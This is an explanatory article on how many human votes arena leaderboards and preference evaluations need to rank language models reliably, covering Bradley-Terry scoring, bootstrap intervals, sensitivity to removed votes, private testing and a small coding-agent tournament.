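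A project can test more directly whether its dataset is large enough by training reward models on a quarter, half and all of it, optimizing a language model against each, and having people compare the outputs. Detecting a 55% win rate between two of those language models would take 1,051 decisive votes, under 2% of the number of comparisons Stiennon and colleagues collected for training.

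## Do arena leaderboards and human evaluations collect enough votes?

A large arena collects enough votes to sort language models into broad tiers, but often too few to rank closely matched models correctly or establish which model is best. Smaller human evaluations often have too few votes to show whether one model beats another. More votes would settle some of these questions, but not those where the lead is too small to mean much or where people voted on the wrong pairs.

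### From votes to ranks

Visitors to Arena can vote for either answer or declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site turned those votes into a ranking. Each win counted twice and each tie counted once for each side, so a tie was worth half a win to each. The site fitted Bradley-Terry scores by maximum likelihood and converted them to Elo points. It then shifted all the scores equally so that a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, had 1,114 points, which did not change the ranking.

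The site estimates uncertainty with the bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing duplicates, and refits the scores. The middle 95% of a model's scores forms its interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

This rule is stricter than an ordinary test of one pair. Suppose model A scores 1,500 and model B scores 1,492, each give or take 5 points. The intervals overlap, so neither model ranks above the other. But the margin of error for the gap is only about 7 points, because two independent errors partly cancel, so an ordinary 5% test would find the 8-point gap significant. The extra caution is useful on a leaderboard, where people compare many pairs at once.

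The bootstrap assumes that votes are independent and that a single score can describe each model. In the 2023–24 votes that *Similar Models, Broken Odds* analyzes, the variance in the results of individual pairs was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. In a smaller 2025 release, the ratio was 1.13. Some of this extra variance may come from pairs that one score per model can't fit, and some from changes in the models or voters over time. If all of it were noise, the 2023–24 intervals would have to be 31% wider, and any estimate of the number of votes needed that assumes independence would have to be 71% larger.

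### Tiers, neighbors and first place

People may use a leaderboard to learn whether a model is strong or middling, which of two models ranked next to each other is better, or which model is best.

About 36% of the votes in the 2023–24 data are ties, which Arena counts as half-wins. With ties counted this way, a 10-point lead means getting 51.4% of the available wins, or 52.2% of the decisive votes at that tie rate. Detecting this lead with 90% power takes about 5,200 decisive votes, or about 8,100 votes including ties.

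An arena compares two models mostly through their results against other models. Without ties, the standard error of a score based on c votes is 2/√c, or about 347/√c in Elo points. At a tie rate of 36%, counting ties as half-wins reduces this to 278/√c, but it also shrinks the gaps between models. The table gives the votes needed to detect a lead with 90% power. The third column is for an ordinary 5% test, and the fourth is for when the two models' intervals must not overlap.

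| Lead in Elo points | Share of wins, ties counted as half | Votes per model, ordinary test | Votes per model, separate intervals | Votes if the two models only meet each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 160 | 250 | 80 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 650 | 1,000 | 325 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 4,100 | 6,300 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 16,200 | 25,400 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 65,000 | 102,000 | 32,500 |
| 3 | 50.4% | 180,000 | 282,000 | 90,000 |

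These are best-case figures, because real opponents vary in quality and some have uncertain scores themselves.

Arena leaderboards easily collect enough votes to sort models into broad tiers. A few hundred votes per model can separate models 100 points apart, and about a thousand can separate models 50 points apart. The 1.8 million votes from 2023–24 average 27,900 for each of the 129 models, which gives an ordinary test a 90% chance of detecting a lead of about 8 points. The 2025 release averages about 5,100 votes for each of its 53 models, which raises the detectable lead to 18 points.

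Neighboring models are often much closer than that. In the sample output of Arena's ranking code, seven consecutive models lie within about 18 points, so the average gap between neighbors is about 3 points. Detecting one such gap takes about 180,000 votes per model, more than six times the 2023–24 average, and putting all seven models in order takes even more.

Establishing which model is best takes enough votes to show that it is clearly ahead of every close rival at once. If the leader is 3 points ahead of six rivals that are tied with each other, this takes roughly 50% more votes than separating it from one of them.

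Some model will top the leaderboard even if none is best. Suppose seven models are equally good and each has 10,000 votes. On average, the model that happens to come first will appear to lead the second by 1.7 points, and its score will be 3.8 points too high. With another 10,000 votes each, a different model may come first.

Very small gaps may also reflect who happened to vote. Lee calculates the effect of a slight correlation among all the votes in a comparison, which could come from a shared influence such as that month's mix of visitors. With a correlation of 0.0001 between any two votes, the number needed to detect a 55% win rate rises from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because the votes can never give more information than 1,000 independent ones. That correlation corresponds to a shared influence that typically moves the win rate by 1.6 percentage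 points, or about 11 Elo points. This shift would be very hard to notice in the votes themselves, and it is several times the typical gap between those seven neighbors.

### How close are the models people compare?

Lee measured margins in existing human evaluations to see how many votes those evaluations would need. The Chatbot Arena data contained 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Lee compared these with 15 pairs from MT-Bench, which used 80 carefully designed questions and had mostly graduate students as voters.

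Most of the comparisons were easy. The median margin was 0.32 on Chatbot Arena and 0.29 on MT-Bench, so the better model typically won about four votes in five. About 30 votes are enough to detect a difference that large. The difficult comparisons are the minority of pairs with a margin of at most 0.10. The last column applies the standard formula, at 5% significance and 90% power, to these close pairs only.

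| Data | Comparisons | Close comparisons | Median votes needed for close ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models | 6 (18%) | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 15 pairs of models | 3 (20%) | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 5,016 pairs of models on single prompts | 710 (14%) | About 1,600 |
| BigCodeArena (code) | 66 pairs of models | 27 (41%) | 1,364 |

The last two medians seem slightly too high. Lee reports median margins of 0.045 for the image comparisons and 0.049 for the code comparisons, and the formula gives about 1,300 and 1,100 votes for these margins.

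Actual vote counts fall well short of these numbers. Lee describes 500 votes or fewer as typical for a pair on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench has 3,355 human votes for its 15 pairs, an average of 224 each. BigCodeArena has 4,731 conversations with votes, at most 72 per pair. Its voters could run the code before choosing, but this didn't prevent close results. They may also have cared about readability or the look of an app, which running the code doesn't settle.

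The counts of close pairs are small, so the percentages are uncertain. Six out of 34 is compatible with a true share from 8% to 34%, and three out of 15 with 7% to 45%. The 34 pairs are also the ones that got the most votes, so they are not a random sample of possible comparisons.

Lee estimated each margin from the same votes being checked for sufficiency, which adds another error. With 200 votes, the standard error of a margin is 0.035, so two equally good models would show an average margin of about 0.03 in one direction or the other. The formula would then recommend roughly 3,300 votes, even though there is no difference to detect.

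This problem is worst for the image and code data, where Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. If one image model's true win rate is 80%, it still has a 12% chance of getting four to six votes out of ten, which would count as close. If the two models are equally good, the result has a 34% chance of not counting as close. So the 14% figure for images isn't a reliable estimate of the share of image comparisons that are truly close.

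The evidence that close pairs really are close is better for Chatbot Arena. Lee compared each pair's margin after the first 50 votes with its final margin. The rank correlation was 0.93, and every pair that looked close after 50 votes still did after more than 200. However, this last result is based on only a handful of pairs.

Lee also argues that carefully chosen questions make differences easier to detect, because win rates vary less between questions on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, where the median variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high. But nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt got only one vote per pair of models, so its win rate was either 0% or 100%, and the calculation counts the noise of that single vote as variation between prompts. MT-Bench questions got several votes, which average out some of the noise. The margins don't clearly support the argument either, since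 the median margin and the margin of the closest tenth of pairs are both slightly smaller on MT-Bench.

None of this affects the paper's main practical advice, which is not to treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two models are equally good. If one model truly wins 55% of decisive votes, a study with 200 votes has a 29% chance of detecting the difference, and one with 500 has a 61% chance. When the 200-vote study does find a significant difference, it will exaggerate its size, because the observed win rate has to reach about 57% to be significant.

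To claim that two models are about equally good, researchers need a different test. It has to show that the win rate lies within a range where differences are too small to matter, such as 45% to 55%. If the models really are equal, this takes about 1,080 decisive votes for a 90% chance of success at 5% significance, which is about as many as it takes to detect a 55% win rate.

### What happens when a few votes disappear

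Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove to change a ranking. They estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but their search is approximate, so a smaller set of votes might have the same effect.

The next table shows how many votes they removed to change which model scored highest, and how many to change which models shared first rank under the interval rule.

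| Arena | Votes | To change the top score | To change the shared first rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Two votes on Chatbot Arena decided the order of two preview versions of GPT-4. In both, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna 13B in one case and StripedHyena 7B in the other. Upsets like these have the most influence on the ranking because they are very unlikely under the fitted scores. One prompt was a request for help making an installable Python package, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged GPT-4-0125-preview's answer clearly better both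 times.

Deleting the two votes and declaring a new winner would still be wrong, because odd votes presumably hurt the other GPT-4 version too, and nobody removed those.

In a contest between only two models, the method measures just the winner's margin. If B beats C with margin m in N votes, B has (½ + m)N wins and C has (½ − m)N, so removing 2mN of B's wins leaves the two models level. That is a fraction 2m of all the votes, however large N is. Removing 2% of the votes therefore erases a 51–49 lead, whether that means 40 out of 2,000 or 20,000 out of a million.

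A 51–49 split could easily be due to chance with 2,000 votes, but with a million votes, B's lead is 20 standard errors. Collecting more votes can therefore show that a small lead is real, but removing the same percentage of votes would still erase it.

In arenas with many models, removing an even smaller percentage of the votes can reverse the order of two models, because most votes don't involve either one. If n models appear equally often and the gap between two of them is D in log-odds, removing about D/n of the votes reverses their order. With two models this is D/2, which equals 2m for close pairs. In an arena of 129 models, removing about 0.045% of the votes, or 800 out of 1.8 million, erases a 10-point lead. If all the removed votes are upsets, about half as many may be enough.

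By the same formula, two votes out of 57,477 imply that the two GPT-4 versions were less than one Elo point apart. They were practically tied, and their ranking was no more meaningful with all the votes included. The result for the top score therefore mostly confirms that the leaderboard had no clear winner.

The shared first rank can also change because the interval rule has a sharp cutoff. With dozens of models, there will often be one whose interval ends just short of the leader's. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes shifted one model's interval slightly, which was enough for it to join the shared first rank.

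Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert voters and careful questions may make it more robust than arenas, but these results can't show that arenas are less reliable. MT-Bench has only six models, so each is in a third of its votes. For the same gap in scores, reversing the order of two models there takes about 20 times as large a percentage of the votes as in an arena with 129 models. The size of the lead matters too. When Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving the second-placed GPT-4 version, overturning the leader took 38 further removals instead of two. When they also deleted the models ranked third to fifth, it took 63.

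Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader than removing carefully chosen ones. When a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes were removed, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, even though removing two particular votes was enough to displace it. In every other arena tested, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

The worst case matters when votes are removed or changed for a reason rather than at random. An operator who filters out suspected bots or duplicate visitors might remove far more than 0.05% of votes, and the choice of filter could decide a close ranking. Someone could also rig votes deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top ranks. The D/n formula suggests about the same number for leads of a few points.

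### Who gets the votes

Arenas spread their votes unevenly across pairs of models. In the 2023–24 data, 129 models make 8,256 possible pairs, but only 2,650 of those pairs have at least 50 decisive votes. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Arena shows a new model especially often after its launch, frequently against its predecessor.

Extra votes reduce uncertainty more for a new model, which has no score yet, than for a model that already has 50,000 votes. Choosing pairs based on earlier votes doesn't by itself bias the maximum-likelihood scores in large samples, as long as the one-score model fits.

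Uneven vote counts make some scores much more precise than others. By the formula above, a model with 30,000 votes has an interval of about 3 points either way, while one with 3,000 votes has an interval of about 10. Under Arena's interval rule, the less certain model can rank higher. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points, give or take 3, and two other models have 1,490 each. The model with 30,000 votes ranks behind the leader because its interval ends at 1,493, below the leader's lower bound of 1,497. The model with 3,000 votes shares first place because its interval reaches 1,500. Readers who look only at the ranks might think it is better than the other model with 1,490 points.

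*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticizes uneven sampling and private testing on Arena. In private testing, a developer enters several unreleased versions of a model and later publishes only the best, which can inflate its score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions with 3,000 votes each. The standard error of each score is about 5 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be 8 points too high. More votes on each version would shrink this error, but 8 points is already more than the gap between many models next to each other on the leaderboard.

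The inflation disappears if the arena discards the test votes and scores the released version only on new ones. Private testing would still give the developer an advantage if the versions really differed, because the developer could release the one visitors liked best. The published score would then be accurate for Arena's visitors, but other users might not like that version as much.

Heavy sampling after launch could also distort comparisons between old and new models if voters or models change over time. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found no sign that this explains why votes between related models are so decisive, because giving every model a separate score for each week made almost no difference. That check doesn't show whether some developers get more precise scores than others.

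### When an arena is small

With few contests, even the broad order can be uncertain. In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament between AI coding agents in which software tests, not human voters, decided the winners. On each turn, an agent added a feature to a real program and hid a bug in it, and its opponent had to find and fix the bug without being told there was one. A match had 30 turns. Eleven agents played 50 matches, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results.

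GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, came first with eight wins, a draw and a loss. Its 95% interval for rank runs from 1 to 5, and its score interval is about 1,400 Elo points wide. The rank intervals of the next five agents also include first place, and the data can't distinguish between any two adjacent agents.

The intervals are so wide partly because each match counts as a single result, so a narrow win over 30 turns affects the scores as much as a large one. The strongest agents also lose very few or no matches in some bootstrap samples, which makes their fitted scores extremely high.

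The tournament results are still enough to sort the agents into tiers. The leader's rank interval ends at 5, while the intervals of the three lowest-ranked agents start at 8 or 9. One of those three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, joined late and played only five matches.

Settling first place would be much more expensive. The top two scores differ by 0.36 units, which implies that the leader would win 59% of decisive matches against the runner-up. Detecting that edge would take about 330 matches between the two, and they played one in the tournament. Minn and colleagues spent about $26 per match to have the agents review each other's code, so 330 matches would cost at least $8,500. The matches would also need new tasks, because repeating the same 30 turns wouldn't provide independent evidence.

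### Does the new version beat the old one?

A developer deciding whether to release a new version of a model can test it directly against the old one or, as an arena would, against a range of other models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* compares these strategies in a simulation based on its fitted Arena scores. The simulation covers 66 pairs of related models, which are either two versions of the same model or two sizes from one generation. In each pair, the newer model receives a set number of decisive votes, which are used to estimate its win rate against the older one.

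The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The middle column uses the same votes as the previous column, but corrects for related models beating each other more decisively than their scores imply.

| Decisive votes | Against other models | Against other models, corrected | Directly against the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
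| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 votes, the error is 1.5 points for direct comparisons and 3.0 points for votes against other models. Tripling the votes reduces the direct error to 0.9 points but the indirect error only to 2.7. The indirect error falls less because using ordinary Bradley-Terry scores to predict a contest between related models introduces a bias of about 2.5 points, which no number of votes against other models can remove.

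In this simulation, the bias in the ordinary scores moves each win rate towards 50%. This changes how large the difference between the versions appears but not its direction, so with enough votes the developer would still correctly conclude which version was better.

A decisive direct vote between two versions of one model also gives about 1.9 times as much information about the gap in their scores as a decisive vote against an equally strong unrelated model. Ties cancel out part of this advantage, because about 44% of votes between versions of one model are ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Getting 1,000 decisive votes therefore takes about 1,790 direct votes, or 1,540 votes against unrelated models. The simulation leaves ties out. It also assumes that every other model's score and the correction for related models are known exactly, which makes both indirect methods look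 better than they would be in practice.

The correction is less dependable on real data. When estimated from the 2023–24 votes and applied to the 2025 release, it overcorrected, making the predicted win rates too lopsided. Overall, the researchers couldn't establish that the corrected predictions were better than the uncorrected ones.

Ordinary leaderboard scores still predicted results between related models fairly well. The same paper fitted scores using only votes between unrelated models, then predicted the win rates between related ones. In the 2025 release, the typical error was 3.1 percentage points, the same as the sampling error of about 240 direct votes. In three tests on models released later in the 2023–24 data, the predictions were as accurate as roughly 360 to 550 direct votes. A developer comparing two versions of a model with only 100 votes may therefore learn more from an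 established leaderboard than from its own test. With 1,000 or more votes, the direct comparison should be more accurate.
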